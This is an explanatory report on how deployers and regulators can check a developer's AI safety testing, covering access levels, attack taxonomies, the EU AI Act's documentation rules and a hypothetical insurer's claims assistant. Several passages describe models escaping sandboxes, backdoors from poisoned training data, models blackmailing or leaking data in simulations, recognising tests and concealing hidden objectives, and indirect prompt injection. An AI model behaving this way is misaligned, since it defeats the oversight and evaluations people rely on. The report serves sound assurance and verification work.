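# What deployers and regulators can verify about a developer's safety testing

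## The parties, the tests and the levels of access

Upstream safety testing is the testing that a developer, the company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model, does before and after release to find out what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for abuse. Most organisations that use AI are deployers, meaning that they use someone else's model in their own products or offices. They see little of the testing beyond what the developer publishes, and regulators often start from the same publications. How far either can check a developer's account depends on who holds which information and what kind of access the checker has to the model.

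The word "upstream" comes from the study of supply chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers and data annotators through cloud companies and model developers to businesses and their customers. Positions in the network are relative, and one company can hold several. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of its own chatbot. The map relies on news reports, press releases and company blogs, so it leaves out private deals, and there is no complete public record of who supplies whom.

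### One request from end to end

A hypothetical health insurer runs a claims assistant for its customers. The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month and can read customer files. Another company developed the model behind it, and the insurer buys access from a third, a cloud company (the host) that runs the model on its own servers.

A policyholder asks the assistant whether her plan covers a course of physiotherapy. She sees a chat window and, a few seconds later, an answer.

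Behind the window, the insurer's application adds a system prompt to her question, a set of standing instructions about tone, scope and what to decline. It also copies in the relevant parts of her file, then sends everything to the host through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. The insurer controls the instructions, the choice of files, any filters of its own and what the assistant may do with an answer. It can log what it sends and receives in every conversation, but it cannot observe what happens in between.

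The host controls the machines and the serving software, and it may screen traffic for abuse. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to *Data protection*, in the AWS user guide, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they have no access to the logs, prompts or replies.

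The host keeps different data for different models. Under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the developer Anthropic. For three other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the developer makes human review a condition of access, so AWS stores prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may review them. A customer that has not agreed to this cannot call the model unless AWS has approved it for an exemption. For the insurer, the stored text could include medical details. The rules also change quickly. In June 2026 AWS still described a setting, required for certain models, that allowed it to share customers' data with developers. By November it described that setting as legacy and said that it shared no customer data with developers.

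The developer controls the training, decides which versions to release and holds the results of its own tests. Under an arrangement like Bedrock's, it does not see the policyholder's question, the insurer's instructions or the answer, so it would learn of a bad answer only if the insurer or the host reported one. If a deployer buys directly from the developer, the developer is also the host and may see more of the traffic, depending on the terms.

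The names for these roles differ between authors and laws. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" only for a firm that adapts a model to a particular use, and "user" for the firm that then works with it. The insurer is both deployer and user. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party they call the user. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, first addressed its advice only to model providers. After public comments, its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) added advice for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them.

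Knowledge, like control, is spread unevenly along the chain. Reed and colleagues describe a developer that knows its model's limits and known failures but not how others will use it. The firm at the other end understands its own use but may not know about failures that someone upstream has already found. They give three reasons why the firm that has to manage a risk may never learn of it. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality, it may be unaware that it created a risk, or the risk may arise only when parts from different suppliers work together.

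Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this last possibility with an imagined chatbot for staff wellbeing. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. His passing complaint ends up as a formal report to his employer. A test of the language model alone would miss the escalation, because another component classified the message as a crisis. The case is hypothetical, so it shows how such an escalation could happen but not how often it does. The insurer's assistant has the same structure, with customer files in place of the message history.

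### What developers test

Developers' safety tests fall roughly into tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards, though one test can serve more than one purpose.

A capability test measures the most that a model can do, especially where the ability could cause harm. The *Issue Brief* on testing before release from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, places these tests after a model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards. Testers use every available aid, including extra training and software tools, to find the upper limit of the model's ability. They also define a threat model, which describes who might misuse the ability, with what resources and to what end. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, a recent example, counts how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model can find again. Claude Mythos 5.2 found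 89.6 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has several options. For the same release, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Whether a model takes access that nobody granted it matters to an insurer whose assistant can open customer files, although these scenarios differ considerably from handling insurance claims.

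Safeguard tests measure how well the protections work once they are in place. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76 per cent of single requests that clearly broke the company's usage policy, with a margin of error of 0.29 points. Anthropic also sent innocent requests on sensitive subjects, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. It ran these tests only in English, so the figure gives no direct evidence of how the model would respond to a policyholder who writes in Spanish.

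Tests differ in method as well as aim. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three methods: benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that can be repeated across models; red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker; and controlled trials with human subjects. Developers use controlled trials for "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. One group uses the model and another uses only web search, and both attempt the same task, such as steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen.

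A safeguard test applies to a particular set of safeguards, and developers can sell the same model with different ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reported that when Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic answers with Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A customer who tests Fable may therefore collect some answers that came from another model.

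The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests when someone trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. The insurer has done the last two by connecting the model to its customer files and building it into an application. The developer has never seen the resulting system, so it cannot repeat its tests there. The insurer has to do the testing instead, and it starts with much less information about the model than the developer has.

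### What a deployer receives

A deployer normally gets terms of service, an interface that accepts and returns text, and a system card, which is the developer's public report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Shorter versions are called model cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on designing biological sequences, the model's capacity to carry out AI research, finding and exploiting software flaws, and the model's replies to harmful and harmless requests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also covers user wellbeing, child safety and bias, and summarises the model's performance in these areas as comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

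Such cards contain much that an insurer can use, but developers write them for all their potential customers. Whether the claims assistant quotes the right policy clause, or reveals one policyholder's file to another, depends on instructions and data that only the insurer has.

Terms of service mainly set out duties. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for the data they and their end users put in and for the content that comes out. AWS may ask a customer how it uses the service and suspend access if the customer does not reply. Under terms like these, the insurer is responsible for what its assistant tells policyholders, but the terms give it no evidence about how the model behaves.

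### Four kinds of access

What anyone can learn about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, and much of the later discussion uses the same categories. The paper takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing and adds a fourth, outside-the-box.

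Black-box access means that a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The tester can run sets of questions and try attacks by hand or by automated search. These tests can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any set of questions. The tester also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, because black-box access is to the system as a whole. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, still treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The paper adds that an auditor can put the same question to an AI system repeatedly, which is hard to do with a company's human recruiters.

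Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. A host might return the probability the model gave each word in its output, or expose some activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. A tester can use the probabilities to see how close the model came to a different answer and adjust an attack accordingly. In the most permissive form, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an outsider can run any procedure on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy it.

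White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune it. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Gradients measure how its output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A tester with this access can compute effective attacks instead of guessing at them, look inside the model for traces of particular knowledge, and retrain it briefly to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

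Outside-the-box information is information about a model that is not contained in the model itself: the training data, the methods, the source code, the results of internal tests and the deployment settings. It helps a tester focus on what the developer did not test, trace a fault to its source and judge whether a claimed remedy was reasonable. The amount provided can vary widely. Casper and colleagues note that a model card contains little of this information compared with full records of training and testing.

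White-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which in turn includes everything in black-box access. Outside-the-box information is separate, and a person can have a lot of either without the other. If the insurer left its cloud host and downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run, it would have white-box access on its own servers. It might still know nothing about the model's training data or the tests that the developer ran. A regulator, by contrast, could have the developer's internal test reports but no way to query the model.

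Authors define white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and the source code, though usually not the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues classify all three as "outside-the-box" access. An audit report or contract that uses the term "white-box access" therefore needs to list what it covers.

The insurer currently has black-box access through the host, plus the small amount of outside-the-box information in the system card. Third-party evaluators, which are independent of both developer and deployer, sometimes negotiate for more access.

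## What has to be verified, and what could make the evidence wrong

Nobody can check a claim unless some observation would count against it. The statement "the model is safe" fails this condition because it leaves open which model it refers to, what people use it for, which harms matter and how many failures are too many. Verification therefore starts with splitting the statement into narrower claims. The health insurer might settle on four:

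- The claims assistant quotes the correct policy clause in at least 95 per cent of ordinary questions about coverage.
- The assistant never shows one policyholder another policyholder's file.
- The model that answers is the model that the developer tested and described in its system card.
- The model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues while it appears to follow its instructions.

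Each claim needs its own threat model, covering anyone or anything that could make the claim false, including but not limited to misuse. For example, a dishonest policyholder could type instructions that trick the assistant into fetching a stranger's file. Even without an attack, a fault in the insurer's search software could attach the wrong file when two customers share a name. A tester who tries only hostile messages or only ordinary questions would probably miss one of these failures.

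### Taxonomies of attack and misuse

A deployer can start from the several lists of threats to AI systems that security researchers have published. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, which sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

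The NIST taxonomy lists four goals for attackers of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images: disrupting the service, making it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, extracting private information, and getting round the restrictions on misuse. Some attackers can only send queries, while others can alter the training data, the model itself or the material the model reads while it works. In an indirect prompt injection attack, for instance, a claimant could hide an instruction in the text of a physiotherapist's invoice that the assistant later reads. Attackers' knowledge, like a tester's access, ranges from black-box to white-box.

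*ATLAS* (2026), a knowledge base from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, arranges attacks by their steps. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, each defined by what an adversary is doing, such as gaining access to a model, keeping a foothold in a system or stealing data. Techniques also carry labels such as "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized", which give a deployer some idea of how far a threat has moved beyond theory. The knowledge base is growing quickly. MITRE (2026) reports that a single project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, partly to cover agents, which are AI systems that take actions with little human oversight.

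The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP (2026), ranks the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection heads the 2026 edition, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it should have). The list also includes supply chains, poisoned data and models, and misinformation.

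Developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, start from scenarios of severe harm. Someone might use a model to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or the model might act outside human control. The developer works out which abilities would make such a scenario realistic and then tests for them.

The attack taxonomies and the frameworks are mostly about who might attack or misuse a model. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave out failures that need no attacker, such as inaccuracy. OWASP's list is broader because it includes misinformation, which a model can produce without anyone's help. The categories on poisoning and supply chains also bear on evidence, because a model that someone has altered may no longer match its test results. But a deployer that relies on a system card also has to ask what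 could make the developer's evidence misleading even if nobody attacks the model.

### Seven ways the evidence can mislead

The list of seven possibilities below is meant to help someone with a developer's test results decide how far to trust them. It is not an established taxonomy, and one case can fall under several headings.

Unintentional gaps in what the tests cover are probably the most common problem. A developer can test carefully, report everything and still fail to test what matters to a particular deployer, as with Anthropic's English-only tests. Vassilev and colleagues add that testers may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find. A test result also describes a model only at the time of testing, and a new attack can make that result out of date.

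In selective reporting, the developer has the missing information but does not publish it. It might run a test five times and report only the best score, drop a benchmark on which the model did badly, or report an average that hides one weak category. A reader of the system card cannot tell whether the developer never ran a test or ran it and left it out. The developer may withhold a result for commercial confidentiality rather than to deceive, but the effect on the reader is the same.

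The tested version may also differ from the served one. A developer may keep training a model or adjusting its filters after some of the tests, and it may later point the same model name to a newer version, sometimes without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, observe that companies serving their own models through an API can replace them unilaterally. The system card may then accurately describe a model that the developer no longer serves to the insurer.

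A host can cause a similar mismatch even if the developer changes nothing. It may save money by storing the model's weights at lower precision, which is called quantisation, or it may put its own filters around the model. Cesarano and Monperrus list both as common steps in turning a trained model into a running service. A dishonest host could also substitute a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one.

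Tampering with the model can also make the evidence wrong. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect performance tests to catch sabotage fairly easily. Subversion is harder to find when it is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can require two triggers at once, such as a type of document and the name of a particular company. The backdoor will then probably stay inactive during the developer's tests, because they are unlikely to include the company's name.

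Planting a backdoor may take little material. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest commercial models are much bigger. A deployer cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

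The usual check in software is to compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the supplier published. A match indicates that nobody has changed the file since the supplier published the hash. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, a match doesn't show how the developer produced the weights, because nobody can repeat a training run and get exactly the same file. A backdoor that entered during training would therefore pass the check.

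Many people who download models seem not to check their origin. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a security scanner and found references to 3,757 of them (22.1 per cent) in open-source projects. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted included a step to verify where a model came from. The flags concern malicious code and hidden changes to a model's structure, not behaviour learned in training. A reference in a project also does not prove that anyone ran the model. The finding would matter to the insurer if it left its cloud host and downloaded an open-weight model.

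Even without tampering, a model may behave differently under test because it recognises the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, list this evaluation awareness among the reasons behavioural tests are insufficient for agents. They cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information in simulated conflicts, and distinguished test settings from deployment. If a model behaves well in a sandbox because it has recognised the set-up as artificial, that is weak evidence of how it would treat real customer files.

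Finally, the deployer's changes can invalidate the developer's evidence. The insurer's system prompt might weaken a refusal that the developer measured, and its database gives the model private information that no upstream test included. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the application around a model can create new openings for attack, including ones that expose the application's own data. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how the parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no software tool records. For example, the insurer's application may rely on answers in a certain format, and a change of prompt could break that format without producing an error message.

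For each problem, the table lists evidence that would reveal it and the minimum access a checker would need to find that evidence. Ruling out a problem usually requires more access.

| What misleads | Evidence that would reveal it | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest gaps in coverage | A comparison of the developer's tests with the deployer's uses; failures when the deployer runs the missing tests | The system card for the comparison; black-box access for the missing tests |
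| Selective reporting | Records of every test planned and run, including repeated and abandoned ones | Outside-the-box information, normally through a regulator or an evaluator with access to internal records |
| Tested version differs from served version | Version names and dates for each result, matched with those of the served model; a change in outputs over time | Outside-the-box information about the tested version; black-box access to detect a later change |
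| Change or substitution by a host | Outputs that differ from those of a trusted copy under the same settings; no valid attestation (a signed, checkable statement of which model ran) where the host promised one | Black-box access to both the host's service and a trusted copy |
| Tampered weights or backdoors | An input that triggers the hidden behaviour; traces in the weights or activations; records of unauthorised changes | Black-box access if the checker knows or happens on the trigger; otherwise usually white-box access or internal records |
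| Different behaviour under test | A difference between obvious tests and realistic ones, or between tests and logs of real use | Black-box access for the difference in behaviour; grey-box access for internal signs that the model recognises a test |
| Changes made by the deployer | Different results when the same tests run on the bare model and on the finished application | Black-box access to both, and the deployer's own record of changes |

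### Existence and absence

One transcript in which the assistant shows a customer somebody else's file proves that this can happen, but no number of clean transcripts can prove that it can't. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in 1,000 tests, yet the insurer, with 200,000 conversations a month, could expect about two cases a month. Clean tests can still support an upper limit on the failure rate if they resemble real use.

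Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. If a developer reports that a model cannot help design a pathogen, its tests establish only that the testers did not get such help. Better prompts, more attempts or some extra training might have succeeded. The claim is therefore only as strong as the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do.

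A hidden objective adds another difficulty, because it may affect how the model behaves during the test. Suppose that a model passes every test for one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds that it has a hidden objective:

new odds = old odds × P(pass | hidden objective) ÷ P(pass | no hidden objective)

Each P is the probability that a model of that kind passes. If a model with a hidden objective always conceals it during testing, it passes as often as a model without one. The two probabilities are then equal, and passing doesn't change the odds, however many tests of the same kind are run.

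### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, which observe only what a model does, cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives or similar properties, even when done well. They criticise AI laws and guidelines for accepting such tests as evidence anyway, and call the result "fragile assurance". A safety claim, even a true one, is fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

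To measure the "audit gap", they estimate two levels of access for each law or guideline. A is the level that its accepted evidence assumes, and V is the level that independent verifiers can obtain. They set V at the highest level that outside evaluators routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. These evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models. They rate a row green if V is at least as high as A, amber if V is lower but controlled access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers do not yet have at scale.

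They coded 21 instruments this way, including laws, voluntary codes, a United Nations resolution and the developers' own safety frameworks. In their table, 16 are amber and three are red: a group of articles in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 on transparency in frontier AI, and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that never became law. The United Nations resolution has no colour. Only Singapore's framework is partly green, because its AI Verify toolkit covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

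Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding depends heavily on judgement. They checked four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts and took the rest from secondary sources and official summaries. Their text also refers to four red rows, but the table has three.

The SB 53 row has a more important problem. Seth and Sankarapu code the evidence that SB 53 accepts as behavioural tests plus documents, exactly as they do for Article 55 of the EU AI Act, yet they rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. They explain that nobody can verify the absence of hidden objectives from such evidence. But the duties they extract from SB 53 are to publish a report on the assessment of catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer the absence of hidden objectives from what they think such a report presupposes. The colour in this row therefore reflects the claim they attribute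 to the law, although they define A as the access that the accepted evidence assumes.

The scale is also doubtful. It runs from behavioural access through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box access to "state-embedded" access, which a government has by law. Seth and Sankarapu credit the scale to Casper and colleagues, who treated outside-the-box information as separate from the other kinds. A regulator who has a developer's internal reports but cannot query the model does not fit between a tester who has API access and one who can see the model's activations.

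Seth and Sankarapu checked whether different codings would change their main finding, that no instrument is fully verifiable with present access. The finding held when they moved five disputed amber rows to green for the claims that tests can settle. This is unsurprising, because the finding follows from their argument about absence claims. Anyone who accepts that argument will find a gap wherever a law presumes such a claim, so the table illustrates the argument but does not independently support it.

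The argument is strongest if concealment is perfect. Suppose instead that a model with a hidden objective reveals it in one test scenario out of 100, independently each time. The model would then have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 scenarios, so passing all of them would be substantial evidence against a hidden objective. Nobody knows the true rate for a given model, or whether it would stay the same for a more capable one, so this calculation cannot certify that a model has no hidden objective. But it does show that behavioural tests can provide evidence against one. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

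They also accept that behavioural evidence is enough to show that a capability is present, and often enough to support moderate claims about bias, robustness or narrow limits on ability. They acknowledge that many laws require documented procedures and incident reports because proof is unattainable, so part of the gap is intentional.

They consider mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, necessary for verifying these claims but still too immature to be sufficient on its own. They propose a voluntary trial in which developers would supply three kinds of internal evidence for a claim. Developers would use a simple classifier to look for a concept in the model's activations, alter activations to find the parts that cause a behaviour, and run a comparison to establish whether those internal features emerged during safety training. An independent verifier would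 repeat the work inside secure hardware, using thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if it was a failure.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that this might replace one fragile kind of evidence with another, since a classifier can give the same result every time without measuring the property that matters. They answer that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fool than one, and that regulators should ask developers for narrower claims if the trial fails. Their example is the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. Because that claim is about behaviour, even a successful trial would not directly establish that a model has no hidden objective.

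Their coding covers developers' duties but not deployers'. The insurer has only black-box access and a system card. Some of the evaluators whose access determines V have more than that, so the insurer's own gap is at least as wide for claims about a model's internals.

### Sorting the insurer's claims

The insurer can use the difference between kinds of claim to decide where its own tests will help. This difference does not depend on the colours in the table.

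Black-box access is enough to verify this claim, because it gives a rate for a defined task and the assistant's answers show whether it quoted the correct policy clause. The insurer can collect a representative set of real questions, have experienced staff mark the answers and see whether the assistant reaches 95 per cent.

The claim that the assistant never shows one customer another's file is an absence claim about observable behaviour. Tests can put an upper bound on how often it does so, but cannot establish that it never will. The insurer can get stronger assurance by redesigning the system so that the database releases only the file of the customer who has logged in. The assistant then has no other file to show, and an ordinary software audit can check the database's rules. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the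 application to limit the harm that its outputs can do.

Seth and Sankarapu's types of claim do not cover identity, meaning whether the model that answers is the one in the system card. Differences in output can disprove that the two are the same. Matching outputs make it more likely, but confirming it requires a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from the tested model to the served one. The insurer cannot build that link without the developer and the host.

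Verifying the claim that the model has no hidden objective means ruling out something inside the model. The insurer's tests might expose such an objective by luck, but clean results would be little evidence of its absence if the model can tell when it is being tested. The insurer can ask whether the developer or an outside evaluator has examined the model's internals and, if so, what they looked for. It can also restrict what the assistant may do with customer files, which limits the damage if the claim is false.

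## What the law makes developers tell deployers

The insurer can ask the developer for its test results, but the developer does not always have to provide them. In the European Union, the insurer's rights depend largely on whether it builds an AI system or only uses one. In the United States, the state laws on the most capable models mostly require developers to publish information, and a few narrower rules cover particular buyers and uses.

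### The minimum list in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be used in many products. *Article 53* gives the developer of such a model two documentation duties, according to the European Commission's online text, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

Point (a) of the article's first paragraph requires the developer to keep technical documentation of the model, including "its training and testing process and the results of ...". The developer must provide this on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Point (b) requires the developer to give companies that intend to build the model into an AI system enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act.

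*Annex XII*, on the same Commission site, sets the minimum that these companies receive. It starts with a general description of the model:

- the tasks it is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can be built into
- the acceptable use policies
- the release date and the methods of distribution
- how it interacts with outside hardware or software
- the versions of any relevant software
- its architecture and number of parameters
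- the type and format of its inputs and outputs
- its licence

The rest covers the model's components and development:

- the technical means needed to integrate it, such as instructions and tools
- the type, format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, its origin and how the developer curated it

The minimum list in Annex XII does not include evaluation results. The word "testing" appears only in the item on data, so a developer could describe where its test questions came from without revealing how many the model answered correctly. The authorities can obtain the results on request, but the list gives companies that build on the model no right to see them. The insurer can read the safeguard results for Claude Opus 4.1 because Anthropic chose to publish them, though Annex XII did not require it.

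The insurer could still argue for more information, because Annex XII is only a minimum and the insurer would struggle to understand a model's limitations without knowing roughly how often the model misreads a policy document. The developer could reply that a written description of known weaknesses is enough, and Article 53 also allows it to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The wording supports a specific question about a limitation better than it supports a demand for full test reports.

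### Who can claim the information

Point (b) does not cover every organisation that the Act calls a deployer. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. It defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

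The insurer built its claims assistant on someone else's model and runs it under its own name. This makes it both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, and as a provider it is entitled to the information in Annex XII. A rival insurer that bought a finished claims chatbot from a software company and used it under that company's brand would be only a deployer. The software company would be entitled to that information, and the rival would depend on what the software company passed on.

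The insurer can address its request to the developer even though it buys the model through a cloud company. Nothing in the wording of Article 53 makes the insurer's claim depend on a contract with the developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's first release through a cloud service as placing it on the EU market, and treat a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository as the model's provider.

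### The Code of Practice and its form

Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to document each model and publish contact details through which "downstream providers", the companies that build on the model, can ask for information. Signatories may use a standard *Model Documentation Form*, which has a column of boxes for each type of recipient. Developers should give downstream providers the items meant for them without waiting for a request, but authorities must request theirs and state a legal basis.

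| Subject | Items for downstream providers | Items for authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the developer and the model; public versions; release dates; any earlier model it derives from | Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash or the web address of the service |
| Size and design | General architecture; a range for the number of parameters | The exact number of parameters; the main design choices |
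| Use | Intended or prohibited uses; suitable systems; licence type; hardware and software needed | The level of access offered through each distribution channel |
| Data | Types of data; broad sources, such as web crawling; curation methods | How the developer obtained and selected the data; its amount, subjects, regions and languages; checks for bias and unsuitable sources |
| Training | None | Main steps and the reasons for them; time, computation and energy used |
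| Evaluation results | None | None |

The authorities' column surprisingly omits evaluation results, which Article 53 explicitly includes in the documentation kept for authorities. The Code covers part of this in its Safety and Security chapter, which deals with the extra documentation for models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

Some of the items reserved for authorities would help the insurer check the claims it wants to check. The languages in the training data would be an early sign of whether the assistant might struggle with a policyholder who writes in Spanish. Evidence of authenticity would help show whether the model that answers is the one in the system card. Downstream providers get the model's name and a list of its public versions, but these do not prove which model is running.

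In one row of the form, developers must tell downstream providers about any extra materials they have released, and the examples include the code used to evaluate the model. If the developer has released that code, the insurer could run the same evaluation itself without receiving the developer's score. The form does not require the developer to release the code.

A downstream provider can also ask a signatory for information that is not on the form. The signatory must supply it if the provider needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system, and to comply with the Act. The signatory has 14 days from receiving the request, except in exceptional circumstances. Trade secrets are protected here too.

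The insurer would probably do best to ask a narrow question, such as whether the developer knows of cases in which the model mixed up two people's documents when both were in its input, and under what conditions this happened. That limitation is directly relevant to the assistant. The developer could much more easily refuse a request for every safety test it has run, because most of those tests have nothing to do with insurance claims.

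Signatories must keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model, but they only have to give downstream providers the latest one. The insurer should therefore save a dated copy of each version it receives. Otherwise, it may be unable to show what the developer had told it by the time the assistant launched.

The 14-day limit comes from the Code, so it binds only developers that have signed it. Other developers must still comply with Article 53 and show the AI Office how they do so. If any developer, signatory or not, fails to provide what the Act requires, a downstream provider can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office. A company that is only a deployer does not have this particular right.

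### Open-source models

Article 53 exempts developers of some open-source models from both documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly. Under its guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if users can reach it only through the developer's own paid platform. Developers of many models loosely called "open" could therefore still have to document them.

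Even for an exempt model, the developer's published information on use must cover at least the model's capabilities, limitations, inputs and outputs, and how to integrate it. If the insurer left its cloud host and ran such a model itself, it would no longer be entitled to the Annex XII documentation, but it could read this public information. It would also have the weights, which Article 53 doesn't require any developer to provide. The exemption doesn't require the developer to publish test results.

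### Instructions for high-risk systems

The part of the Act on high-risk AI systems does require providers to give deployers test results. A system is high-risk if errors in its use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of such a system to supply instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system for and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe known circumstances that could reduce this performance or create risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

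Whether this helps the insurer depends on what its assistant does. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted, includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. That entry probably doesn't apply to an assistant that only explains what a plan covers, but it would apply if the insurer also used the assistant to estimate policyholders' health risks and set their premiums.

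The provider of the finished system must write the instructions, even if it did not train the model. An insurer that buys a finished pricing system receives test results in the instructions, but an insurer that builds its own must produce those results and needs information from its suppliers to do so.

Providers also have to tell deployers about some problems that appear later. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. This duty covers only non-compliance, so a deployer cannot count on hearing about every change in a model's behaviour.

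### Duties between suppliers

Article 25 governs what suppliers owe to the provider of a high-risk system. A company can become that provider without building a system from scratch. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

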